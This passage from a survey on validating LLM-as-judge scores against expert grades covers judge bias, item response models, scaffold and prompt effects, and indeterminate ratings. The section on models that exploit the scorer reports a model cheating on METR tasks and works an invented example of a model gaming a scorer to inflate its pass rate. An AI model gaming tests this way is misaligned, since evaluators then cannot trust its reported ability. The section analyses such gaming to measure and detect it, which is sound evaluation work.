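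Some of that variance has causes other than the judge ignoring the rubric. The prompt told judges to decide how much weight each criterion deserved for the task, so a judge that followed this instruction perfectly would still look inconsistent in a regression that uses the same weights for every task. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the software also failed to extract about 13% to 17% of ratings in the two settings with these results, and recorded them as ties. These causes are unlikely to account for all of a figure near 90%, but they mean it overstates how often the judge ignored the rubric.

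### Coherence scores that tracked accuracy

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared traits across automated and human graders. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the interpretations. Trained human raters graded 60 of them, with three raters for each. The table gives rank correlations between the models' average scores.

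| | Human accuracy | Human nuance | Human coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Judge correctness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Judge coherence | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The judge's scores followed almost the reverse of the pattern that discriminant validity requires. Its coherence score tracked human ratings of accuracy better than its correctness score did, and its correctness score tracked human ratings of coherence.

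With only five models, the pattern is very fragile. An approximate 95% interval for the 0.63 correlation runs from −0.57 to 0.97. The judge's average coherence scores for Command R+ and Llama 4 Scout were 4.997 and 4.994 out of 5. If those two scores had been swapped, the correlation between the judge's and the human coherence scores would have been 0.67 instead of 0.36. Each model's human average also came from 12 interpretations of different excerpts, so it partly reflects which excerpts the researchers sampled.

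Individual outputs are more informative here. The judge gave 59 of the 60 interpretations the top score for coherence, so that score could hardly distinguish good interpretations from bad ones. Its faithfulness score varied more, and some of the largest disagreements with the human raters had a clear pattern. In one case, an interviewer reacted with surprise, and a model described the interviewer as astonished. The human raters gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not said so explicitly. Another interpretation repeated the topic of its excerpt. The human raters found it weak, but the judge gave it full marks.

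The judge seems to have scored faithfulness by closeness to the speaker's words, while the raters looked for the speaker's meaning. The few examples were chosen for their large disagreements, so they can't show how common this was. They do show that the graders were measuring different things, which a correlation between five averages can't show.

### Item response models of judges

Item response theory, which testing companies use to analyse exam questions, applies the same ideas to scores with a few ordered levels. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven judges of summaries, conversations, answers to user requests and AI-generated images. Their graded response model gives the probability that a judge with prompt $p$ scores output $j$ at level $k$ or higher:

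$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})\right]}$$

The parameter $\theta_j$ is the output's position on the judge's quality scale. The discrimination $\alpha_p$ is how sharply scores respond to that position, much like a loading. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the position at which the probability of a score of $k$ or more is 50%, so a lenient prompt has lower thresholds.

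Choi and colleagues gave each judge four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. All four share the same $\theta_j$ for an output, but each has its own discriminations and thresholds. They measured a judge's consistency by how much its use of the scale changes with the wording, and by its reliability, the share of variance in estimated quality that isn't estimation error. No judge met the researchers' cutoffs for both measures on every criterion. Judges of images were especially sensitive to wording, yet their reliability within the model was 0.80 to 0.96.

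The comparison with human ratings bears more directly on whether scores and grades share a trait. For summary coherence, each judge's typical $\theta$ rose steadily with the human score. Choi and colleagues call this a calibration mismatch, meaning that the judge measures the same quality as the human raters but on a different scale, so rescaling may fix it. For one measure of image quality, $\theta$ levelled off or fell as the human score rose. Choi and colleagues call this a validity gap, meaning that the judge responds to something other than what people rated, so rescaling would not help.

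The distinction is useful, but a rising line is weak evidence that two graders measure the same quality. The hypothetical judge that scored only fluency would also have produced a rising line, because the expert's grades depended partly on fluency. In the text tasks, judge and human scores had correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.5, low enough that the judge could have been measuring a different trait.

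Treating $\theta_j$ as the output's genuine quality, as the paper does, is also a problem. The model estimates each judge's $\theta$ from four nearly identical prompts to that judge. Anything the judge rewards under all four, such as length, becomes part of $\theta$ and raises the apparent reliability. The paper's measure of distance from human judgement can also miss disagreement about individual outputs, because it compares only the overall distributions of $\theta$ for the judge and for people. A judge that ranked every output in the opposite order from people could have the same distribution and a distance of zero.

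The same kind of model could test invariance between AI systems. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, and the threshold for a score of at least 4 is 1.0 for outputs from scaffold A but 0.5 for outputs from B. An output with a $\theta$ of 0.75 then has a 38% chance of scoring at least 4 if it comes from A, and a 62% chance if it comes from B. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and test for it to find exam questions that are harder for one group of students than for equally able students in another. Choi and colleagues leave this test for future work, so their results show how stable judges are when the prompt changes slightly, but not whether judges apply the same thresholds to different systems.

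### Large factors that mean something else

A factor is only a pattern in correlations, and the analyst chooses its name. For example, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard factor models extracted one dominant factor from benchmark scores on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The factor appeared to be a proxy for model size, though a researcher might easily have called it general ability.

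Kearns's alternative includes size as an explicit variable that affects a model's capabilities, which in turn affect its scores, with some measurement error. This version removed the dominant factor and fitted better once the analysis accounted for its complexity. It also predicted results on new benchmarks better than methods based on the relation between size and performance.

Judges' ratings can have the same problem as these benchmark scores. If longer answers get higher marks on every criterion, the first factor in a judge's ratings may be length. Including length as a measured variable would reveal this, but it wouldn't show whether the longer answers deserved their marks. Similarly, Kearns's model doesn't show that larger models lack a real general ability.

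The most serious difficulty is a factor that several graders share for the wrong reason. Contreras compared three sources of ratings for a trait called responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. Three judges' average ratings correlated at 0.59 with human ratings. The models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges but at only 0.18 with people. If one common trait explained all three, with loadings $a$ for self-report, $b$ for judges and $c$ for people, then

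$$r_{\text{self, human}}=ac\;\ge\;(ab)(bc)=r_{\text{self, judge}}\;r_{\text{judge, human}}$$

because $b^2$ can't be more than 1. The right-hand side is about 0.32, so the observed 0.18 is too low. Language models may therefore share an idea of responsiveness that people don't. The 95% interval for the shortfall includes zero, though, and Contreras treats the result as only suggestive. Random error in the human ratings can't explain it away, since that would lower both sides in proportion.

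Contreras's comparison of verbosity ratings is also weaker than it looks. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, and the human ratings at 0.44. But the human ratings, averaged for each model, had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for that raises the human correlation to about $0.44/\sqrt{0.31}=0.79$, so people may have relied on length nearly as much as the judges did.

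Adding judges does little to protect against a shared factor, particularly if the judges are related. Anand found that five open-weight judges differed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. An evaluator could give each family its own method factor, but a preference common to every family would still be mistaken for quality.

Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to make the methods as different as possible. For code, the evaluator could add hidden tests, whose results don't depend on how confident the explanation sounds. For a research report, a person could check each citation without reading the prose. If the judge's accuracy score tracks these measures as well as it tracks experts' overall impressions, shared taste in writing is less likely to explain the judge's agreement with the experts.

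### Analysing outputs and adding experts

Evaluators often have too few models for a factor analysis. A correlation of 0.40 is barely significant with 25 models, and Contreras estimates that confirming one reliably would take about 50. Feuer and colleagues report that the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in Arena-Hard Auto's final rankings, which they take as a sign that the ranking method hides uncertainty. But each of their sets contained only about a dozen models, and a regression with five predictors will almost always fit so few points closely. The models evaluators most want to compare are also often similar, which adds to the problem. When Anand restricted the analysis to ten frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of the four item sets.

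Defenders of this view can reply that the analysis should treat each output as a data point. With 300 independent outputs, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.58. Analysing outputs within each scaffold also prevents a few very weak models from making every criterion look alike. The analysis has to allow for outputs from the same task or model being partly dependent, since 300 answers to ten questions contain much less information than answers to 300 different questions.

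The evaluator must still keep the conditions separate and estimate an intercept for each, because correlations within each scaffold would not reveal the error in the two-scaffold example.

Using several experts and keeping their grades separate instead of averaging them solves the earlier problem of a model that no data could contradict. If three experts and a judge each score accuracy and clarity, there are 28 correlations. The model has 13 unknowns: eight trait loadings, one method loading for each grader, and the correlation between the traits. The data could therefore contradict it in 15 independent ways. The model also allows each expert to have a halo, which matters because Sunkavalli found that trained people could have at least as much halo as the judges. The remaining weakness is any bias that all three experts share with the judge.

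This takes a lot of grading. With 150 outputs from each of two scaffolds, three experts would each have to read all 300, for a total of 900 readings. Estimating the two mean gaps takes only 300 readings, with one expert per output, and is usually a better use of the experts' time for a single comparison of average expert grades. The larger study makes more sense when an evaluator plans to use the same judge for months on systems that keep improving, or when developers will train models to raise the judge's scores. In those cases, scores from a judge that mostly rewards fluency could rise steadily while accuracy stayed the same.

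## Whether a validation carries over to new conditions

The four views all start from expert grades for some outputs and differ mainly on how far those grades can support scores for other outputs. A grader that matched experts under one condition can fail under another in three ways, and detecting each requires different data.

| Failure | Effect on a comparison between systems | Expert grades needed to detect it |
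|---|---|---|
| Constant shift: the grader is too generous or too severe by the same amount in every condition | None, although every absolute score is wrong | A sample from any condition |
| Shift that differs by condition | Can put the worse system first | A sample from each condition |
| Loss of ranking: within a condition, better outputs no longer get higher scores | Hides real differences, and subtracting a gap can't recover them | Many outputs of varied quality from the new condition |

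### A new prompt for the evaluated model

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared four judges with 15 counselling experts on 18 simulated sessions in Japanese. In each session, one language model counselled another that played a client with a problem at work. GPT-4 Turbo conducted six sessions with a one-line instruction to be supportive and encouraging, and six with a structured prompt that told it to reflect the client's words back twice before each question. Claude 3 Opus conducted the other six with the structured prompt.

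The experts rated each session from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for four skills from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. An expert who took on a client profile rated all three sessions for that profile without knowing which was which, so differences in severity between experts largely cancel out. Each session received eight to ten expert ratings, and each judge scored it three times. These are the average scores for overall quality in GPT-4 Turbo's sessions:

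| Grader | One-line prompt | Structured prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | +0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | −0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | −0.47 |

Every judge was too generous under both prompts, but much more so with the one-line prompt, which produced the weaker sessions. GPT-5.5's scores exceeded the experts' by 2.22 points with that prompt and by 0.92 with the structured one. A developer who used GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 to choose between the prompts would have kept the one-line prompt, which the experts rated lower. Noise in the expert grades is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because when Kiuchi and colleagues compared the two prompts within each expert's ratings, the structured prompt led by 0.80 points (95% interval 0.44 to 1.16).

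The study separates three properties that evaluators easily confuse: how repeatable a judge's scores are, how close they are to the experts' scores, and whether they differ between conditions as the experts' scores do. Repeatability, measured as the correlation between repeated runs, ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 depending on the judge and the skill. For partnership, one of the four skills, it was at least 0.90 for every judge. Yet on that skill, Gemini's scores showed a benefit of 2.92 points from the structured prompt, compared with 1.11 in the experts' scores.

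Closeness to the experts' ratings was no better a guide to whether a judge would rank the prompts correctly. Averaged over all five ratings, Claude Opus 4.8 was closest, with a mean absolute difference of 0.60, and Gemini was furthest, at 1.21. But Gemini was the only judge to put the three kinds of session in the experts' order for overall quality. This isn't strong evidence in Gemini's favor, since its three averages all lay between 4.72 and 5.00. Still, an evaluator who picked the judge with the smallest average error would have picked one whose scores barely differed between the prompts.

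The judges' written reasons often praised a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts wanted more emotional depth. The structured prompt may have been at a disadvantage on planning. It listed seven questions, each preceded by two reflections, which would take 21 turns, but the counsellor had only ten. If GPT-4 Turbo followed the instructions, it never reached the questions about next steps. However, all four judges gave higher overall scores to Claude 3 Opus, which had the same prompt, so the turn limit is probably not the whole explanation.

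The expert grades also have weaknesses. A single expert's reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26 for overall quality and three of the four skills. For the fourth, responding to a client's arguments against change, it was 0.03, probably because the simulated clients offered little resistance. Each of the three kinds of session also kept the same code name throughout, so an expert who rated several profiles could have learned which name to favour.

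The study averaged grades from eight to ten experts, which let it detect both a constant shift and a shift that differs by condition, and it found both. With only six sessions per condition, it could not reliably detect a loss of ranking within a condition. All the sessions date from April 2024, and only one comparison changes the prompt while keeping the counsellor the same. The result therefore shows that changing the prompt can reverse a judge's verdict, but not how often this happens.

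### New agents and scaffolds

Researchers often test a grader on examples they have built themselves, and its accuracy on those examples can be a poor guide to its accuracy on real agents. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 synthetic websites with 369 tasks for web agents, such as finding a highly rated café on a map. They graded every attempt in two ways. Programs called verifiers checked the server's log of requests, and a judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, read a rubric, the log and the screenshots.

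The first test used 183 recordings of people completing the tasks. For each one, the researchers added an empty attempt and a copy that stopped just before the last required step. The second was an audit in which a person labelled 120 attempts by ten agents without seeing either grader's verdict.

| Grader | Accuracy on recordings and altered copies | Accuracy on agents' attempts (95% interval) |
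|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | 98.9% | 88.9% (81.0 to 94.8) |
| Judge | 98.2% | 92.2% (84.5 to 98.1) |

Both graders did worse on the agents, but the change of output may not explain the whole drop. The researchers had left recordings that the verifiers rejected out of the first test, which raised the verifiers' accuracy. The audit also used an earlier set of tasks, some with faulty checks that the researchers later fixed. Still, an evaluator who saw only the first test would have expected the verifiers to get about one verdict in a hundred wrong, while the audit suggests about one in nine.

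The audit averaged only 12 attempts per agent, and the paper reports the results for all agents together, so the results can show a shift in the overall pass rate but not whether either grader favours particular agents. For individual agents, Pham-Dinh and colleagues report how often the two automated graders agreed with each other, which ranged from 90.5% for Qwen3.5-9B to 95.9% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

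Most of the variation in disagreement between agents seems to come from their different success rates rather than from the judge being less dependable for some agents. Most disagreements were attempts that the judge passed and the verifiers failed, and an agent that completes more tasks gives the judge more opportunities to pass one wrongly. For each of the ten agents, the verifiers rejected between 12% and 17% of the attempts that the judge had passed. The agents' success rates varied much more, from 25.5% to 54.7% by the judge's count.

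In the published counts, the choice between the judge and the verifiers hardly affects the agents' ranking. The judge's pass rate was 1.4 to 6.8 points higher than the verifiers', depending on the agent, but switching graders changes the order of only two pairs of agents. In both pairs, the agents' scores from the judge differed by one task out of 369.

Agreement between the two graders can't reveal errors they share. The audit included 30 attempts that both graders had marked as failures, and the person judged three of them to be successes. The graders agreed that 60% of all attempts had failed, so the audit implies that both missed a success in about 6% of all attempts. These shared errors would account for most of the judge's total error of 7.8%. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and far too few to show whether the missed successes were concentrated in certain agents.

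The study also can't separate a change of scaffold from a change of model, because six of the ten agents ran only in their own software in the main comparison. In one side test, Fara1.5-4B completed 48.4% of 62 tasks in its own scaffold and about 34.7% in the researchers' scaffold. Both figures came from the verifiers, whose errors could differ between the two scaffolds, and the audit did not cover Fara's runs in the researchers' scaffold.

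None of these studies compares scaffolds using a separate set of expert grades for each. Slonim and colleagues came closest, with experts grading traces from two configurations of Google's geospatial agent, but the published gap combines the two.

### Agent error and grading error

In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) examined a scaffold change that affects how clearly an agent states its answer. They gave LAMBDA, a data analysis agent, 153 questions with numerical answers. LAMBDA is designed for conversation, so it usually ends a turn with suggestions for further work, which often contain more numbers. When the grading software couldn't identify an answer, the new scaffold sent up to two follow-up prompts asking for a single number.

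One grader was a program that picked out candidate numbers and accepted any within 2% of the correct answer. When the program rejected an answer, GPT-4o mini looked for the intended answer in the full output and allowed a 3% error. A person then read every transcript and found that LAMBDA had reached the correct answer on 72 tasks. The table shows how many of those 72 each method recognised.

| Grading method | With follow-up prompts | Without |
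|---|---|---|
| Program that takes the last number in the output | 19 | Not reported |
| Program that first looks for the passage answering the question | 62 | 17 |
| Better program, then GPT-4o mini | 70 | 25 |

None of the grading methods passed a wrong answer, so every grading error was a correct answer marked as a failure. When LAMBDA was given follow-up prompts, the crudest program would have failed it on 134 tasks, 53 of them wrongly. The best method failed it on 83, two of them wrongly. A developer who took the crudest program's results as a measure of the agent's ability would have tried to fix many analyses that were already correct.

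The comparison between scaffolds is harder to interpret. Follow-up prompts raised the pass rate under the best method from 16% to 46%, and Zheng and Hsu report this partly as a rise in the grader's recall (the share of correct answers it passes), from 35% to 97%. But the person's labels describe complete transcripts, including anything the agent wrote after the follow-up, and nobody labelled the first responses separately. If the 45 additional correct answers were already in the first responses, hidden among other numbers, the whole 30-point gain came from easier grading. If LAMBDA had not yet stated them, the first scaffold produced less useful responses, and the grader was right to fail them.

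The evidence is mixed on whether the agent already had the answer before the follow-up. Repeating the original question in the follow-up didn't help, which suggests that the agent had the answer and only needed to know the format. But GPT-4o mini found no answer in 78 of the 94 first responses that later became gradable. To settle the question, a person would have to read those first responses without seeing what came next.

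The single annotator also saw the automated grades during an initial pass through short excerpts, and used the same 3% tolerance as GPT-4o mini. That probably matters little for numerical answers, but it would matter more for a written analysis. With follow-up prompts, the study could detect a shift in the pass rate and a failure by the automated grader to tell right answers from wrong ones. It had human labels for only one scaffold, so it could not measure whether the gap between automated and human grades differed between scaffolds.

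### Stronger models and subtler mistakes

A judge that works well on today's models may do worse on their successors, whose mistakes could be harder to notice. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with two groups of models, one mostly older and weaker, the other mostly newer and stronger. Each test item was a question with one right and one wrong response, both from the same model. The judge saw each pair in both orders and was counted as correct only if it chose the right response both times. Both groups answered the same questions, so differences in question difficulty could not explain the results.

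These results are for olympiad-style mathematics questions that the judges had not seen in training. The "trained" judges learned from weaker models' responses by a combination of two common methods.

| Judge | Untrained, weaker → stronger responses | Trained, weaker → stronger responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% → 27.8% | 58.5% → 55.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8% → 29.1% | 56.7% → 53.3% |
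| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8% → 38.0% | 71.4% → 65.2% |

Accuracy fell in every case. Singh and colleagues emphasise that the trained judges had learned from out-of-date responses, and retraining them on stronger models' responses raised accuracy on those responses by 0.3 to 7.6 points, depending on the judge and the training method. But the untrained judges, which had learned from neither set of responses, lost accuracy too, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. So at least part of the drop probably occurs because the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, and retraining may not remove that part.

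Changing the questions could matter as much as changing the models. The trained Mistral judge scored 76.9% on new responses to questions from its training set and 71.4% on unfamiliar questions, although the untrained version scored about the same on both sets. An evaluator who validates a judge on the questions used to train it will therefore overestimate how well it performs on unfamiliar ones.

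The drop was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the trained judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points. Each accuracy figure is based on 2,500 pairs, so the difference between two figures has a margin of error of up to about 2.8 points, and any one of those losses could be due to chance. The judges were also small models, and even the stronger models they judged are now old.

This design can detect whether a judge gets worse at ranking responses, but not whether its scores shift up or down overall. The judge chose between two responses from the same model, so raising the scores of everything that model wrote would not have changed its choices. Those choices were compared with an answer key rather than expert grades. A study from March 2026 also found that the accuracy of safety judges varied with the model they were judging.

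The best evidence from expert grades across several models is still the mathematical olympiad study by Petrov and colleagues, in which o4-mini scored o1-pro's proofs far too high. Checking o4-mini only on DeepSeek-R1's proofs would have made it look like an excellent judge.

### Models that exploit the scorer

A more capable model can also find a way to pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

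Suppose, in an invented case, that an old model and a new one each honestly complete half of a set of tasks. The scorer wrongly passes 2% of the old model's failures, but the new model finds an exploit for 30% of its own. The pass rates are then

$$0.5+0.5\times0.02=51\%\qquad\qquad0.5+0.5\times0.30=65\%$$

The new model appears to lead by 14 points when the true difference is zero. The scorer's code hasn't changed, and a validation on the old model's outputs would have been accurate for that model. This shift differs by condition and tends to grow as models get better at finding exploits. Evaluators can catch it only if someone inspects how the new model passed, as maintainers do when deciding whether to merge a patch. METR's figures also show that evaluators have to choose how to score cheating before they have a single score to validate.

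### Changes to the judge

To measure the effect of changing the judge, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had many judge designs score the same outputs. For ratings of how toxic or positive a sentence was, they used every combination of ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four scales, which gave 120 judge designs for each task. Paid members of the public supplied the reference ratings, with 10 people per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity.

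When scores were converted to a scale from 1 to 7, the average design scored only 0.11 points too high or too low. But changing the scale alone could move a judge's average score by up to 0.93 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because they treated zero as neutral instead of as the middle of the range. Longer prompts with examples reduced this problem.

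The large changes in leniency on the question-answering task matter less than they sound. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes, and the average judge was right 96.5% of the time. That leaves about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. At that error rate, the 28.9-point drop under detailed prompts turns about six wrong passes into six wrong failures, which lowers the pass rate by

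$$\frac{2\times0.289\times21}{600}\approx2.0\text{ points}$$

The largest effect of changing the model was 56.1 points, which by the same calculation would shift the pass rate by about 4 points.

The accuracy figure depends partly on the judges' own verdicts. When at least 90% of the 60 judge designs for this task gave the same verdict, the researchers took it as correct. This rule determined 553 of the 600 labels, so the study would have missed almost any error that most of the judges shared. Every answer came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the study can detect a constant shift between judge designs but not whether a new design favours one evaluated system over another. No expert graded the outputs in either task.

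The judge's instructions can matter too. Pham-Dinh and colleagues also used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select training data, instructing it to assess the whole attempt instead of following a rubric for each step. For the same untrained agent, its agreement with the verifiers was 87.1%, compared with 92.4% for the rubric-based judge. The sets of tasks were not identical, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference. Still, an evaluator who had validated only the rubric-based judge could not assume the same agreement for the other.

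### From benchmark to deployment

*TraceDance* (2026) builds its tasks from traces of real use, which makes them more like deployment, and reports 81.0% agreement between its judge and people. Realistic tasks remove one reason a validation might fail in practice. But the agreement figure is much less informative about whether scores from those tasks can be used to make a comparison.

If the verdicts are pass or fail, the judge and the people disagreed on 19.0% of them. The judge's pass rate could be exactly right if the disagreements cancel out, or wrong by as much as 19 points if they all go the same way. If the judge disagreed with people at this rate on each of two systems but erred in opposite directions, the difference between the systems' pass rates could be wrong by 38 points. An extreme case is unlikely, but to rule it out, the evaluator needs to know how many wrong passes and wrong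 failures the judge gave each system.

Testing whether a validation carries over to deployment would require experts to grade outputs from both the benchmark and real use, with the same rubric and over the same period. None of the studies here made that comparison. So when a judge has been validated only on benchmark tasks, there is no direct evidence of how closely its scores match expert grades in deployment, even if they matched closely on the benchmark.

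### The four views applied to the counselling scores

The counselling study has expert grades from every condition, so it is possible to see what each view would do with GPT-5.5's reversal.

A single expert had a reliability of roughly 0.25, so a judge could meet the first view's standard with a correlation of only about 0.5 with the experts' shared opinion and still reverse the order of the prompts. GPT-5.5 would fail the stricter version, which reports the mean gap in each condition, because its gaps under the two prompts are so far apart. The first view is more favourable for the web agents. The judge matched the human label on 92.2% of attempts, and two people matched each other on 93.2%, although neither figure is available for individual agents.

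The second view would model the gap. For GPT-4 Turbo's sessions, the regression is

$$\text{gap}=2.22-1.30\times\text{structured}$$

where "structured" is 1 for the structured prompt and 0 otherwise. Kiuchi and colleagues ran a similar analysis across all the graders and conditions, and found significant interactions for overall quality and three of the four skills. The exception was empathy, with a p-value of 0.115, but that doesn't show that the judges treated the prompts equally. GPT-5.5's empathy gap was 1.28 with the one-line prompt and 0.88 with the structured one. The next step would be to add a measure of how quickly each session moved to a plan, since the judges' reasons suggest that they rewarded this. With only 12 sessions from GPT-4 Turbo, the estimate would be very rough.

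On the third view, the evaluator would correct the scores, and the result depends on where the calibration sample comes from. Subtracting the gap of 2.22 from both averages gives 2.39 for the one-line prompt and 1.92 for the structured one, which is still the wrong order. The audit that Landesberg and Narayan propose would probably have caught this, because the structured prompt's corrected average is 1.30 points below the experts' average. Subtracting each prompt's own gap gives the experts' averages exactly, but only because the experts graded all 12 sessions. The judge would save expert time only if it then scored many more sessions with the same two prompts.

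Someone who holds the fourth view would reject the overall score because the same quality earns a different score under each prompt. They would also question what the overall score measures. GPT-5.5 rated the structured sessions higher on three of the four skills but lower overall, so something other than those skills must have influenced its overall score. Averaging the four skill scores instead gives a very different result.

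| Grader | Effect of the structured prompt on the overall score | Effect on the average of the four skill scores |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.06 | +0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −0.47 | +1.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.20 | +1.61 |

All four judges now score the structured prompt higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 gives almost the same difference as the experts. The judges could apparently recognise the better counselling when they had to look for specific skills, but not when they had to give a general verdict. Asking about specific skills is more useful than subtracting a gap, since it might also work for a third prompt that no expert has graded. But the pattern comes from six sessions per prompt and was visible only after the experts had graded them, so an evaluator would need to test it on new sessions before relying on it.

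## Whether the expert grade is the right reference

All four views take the expert grade as the standard, but some outputs may have no single correct grade, and even a grade that experts agree on may be a poor guide to how well an output works in use. GPT-5.5 ranked the two counselling prompts wrongly only if the experts ranked them correctly. A language model played the clients, so nobody could check which prompt would have helped a real client.

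### Outputs with more than one acceptable grade

The noise ceiling on a judge's correlation with experts assumes that experts disagree because of random error, which averaging removes. But careful experts can also disagree because a rubric has more than one reasonable reading. Suppose a rubric asks whether a lesson plan suits beginners without saying what the beginners already know. A single expert could consider both a pass and a fail correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* and later named it rating indeterminacy.

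Most validations use forced choice, where each rater must pick one grade. Raters could instead mark every grade they find reasonable, a selection Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. In this invented case, experts who would accept either grade always choose "fail" when they have to pick one.

| | Only a pass is acceptable | Only a fail is acceptable | Either is acceptable | Choose "pass" if forced | Accept a pass |
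|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Output 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |

When experts must choose either pass or fail, the two outputs get the same 40–60 split, even though most experts would accept a pass for the second and not for the first. Taking the majority grade then discards the split, so the validation counts both outputs as failures.

If $s_P$ is the share of experts who accept only a pass, $s_E$ the share who accept either grade, and $f$ the share of that second group who choose "pass" when forced, then

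$$\text{recorded passes}=s_P+f\,s_E\qquad\qquad\text{experts who accept a pass}=s_P+s_E$$

The forced grades give only the left-hand total, and many combinations of $s_P$, $s_E$ and $f$ produce the same total. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains even when raters make no mistakes, unless the form has a separate option for every possible response set. Adding a "both are reasonable" option to a pass-or-fail form would meet this condition.

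This matters for choosing a judge because judges and people may settle doubtful cases differently. Suppose experts grade 100 outputs and fail all 30 that could reasonably get either grade. One judge grades the 70 clear cases correctly but passes the doubtful ones, so it agrees with the experts 70% of the time. Another judge gets 15 clear cases wrong but fails the doubtful ones, so it agrees 85% of the time. Standard validation selects the second judge, although the first never gave a grade the experts would have found unreasonable.

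It can also distort a comparison between conditions. If a judge and the experts agree about which grades are acceptable and differ only in how they settle doubtful cases, the judge's gap in condition $c$ is

$$\text{gap}_c=s_{E,c}\,(f_{\text{judge}}-f_{\text{expert}})$$

where $s_{E,c}$ is now the average share over the outputs in that condition. Suppose the judge always passes doubtful outputs and the experts always fail them. If 10% of scaffold A's outputs are doubtful and 30% of B's are, the judge gives B a 20-point advantage that the experts don't. A calibration sample from each scaffold would remove the advantage, but only by adopting the experts' habit of failing doubtful outputs.

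### The judge that was 34% worse

To see how much this matters with real ratings, Guerdan and colleagues tested five language models as judges of toxic language in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with human ratings. They measured how often a filter based on the judge's ratings would make the same decision as one based on human ratings. But the human raters had to choose a single option, so nobody knew what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers called this share $\beta$ and tried several values.

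| Assumed $\beta$ | Consistency of the judge that best matched majority labels | Consistency of the best judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.61 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 0.2 | 0.68 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.68 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 0.3 | 0.55 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.84 (Mistral Small) |
| 0.4 | 0.42 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1.00 (Mistral Small) |

The paper's headline claim is that standard validation can select a judge 34% worse than the alternative. This figure comes from the third row, where 0.55 is about 34% below 0.84. When $\beta$ was 0.2 or less, standard validation chose the best judge.

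So the result depends on a number that the researchers assumed, and setting $\beta$ at 0.3 is a strong assumption. If there were only two labels and a comment counted as toxic when at least half of raters accepted that label, it would count as toxic even if only 29% had chosen it, because 30% of the other 71% would be assumed to accept it too ($0.29+0.3\times0.71\approx0.50$).

To support the value, Guerdan and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from the judges' own answers. The estimate was 0.32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.44 for Mistral Small, which they describe as the two models closest to people, but between 0.04 and 0.11 for the other three. This argument is partly circular, because Mistral Small is close to people on this measure only if $\beta$ is high. When $\beta$ was zero, it made the same decision as people on only 6% of comments.

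The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), is better evidence. It used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and found that standard validation selected judges up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Like the 34% figure, this is the largest loss found, and the typical loss may be much smaller.

Response sets take little extra work to add for outputs that several experts grade anyway. They give each condition a lower pass rate, which counts only outputs that must pass, and an upper one, which also counts those that could reasonably pass or fail. If condition B's lower rate is above condition A's upper rate, B is better however anyone settles the doubtful cases. If the two ranges overlap, the evaluator has to decide what the rubric means before asking which judge applies it correctly.

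### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Even a clear rubric can leave out what matters to users. Most of the evidence on this comes from software, where a project's maintainers routinely decide whether to accept, or "merge", a proposed change to the code. A merge decision is still an expert grade, but it is closer to actual use than a test result is.

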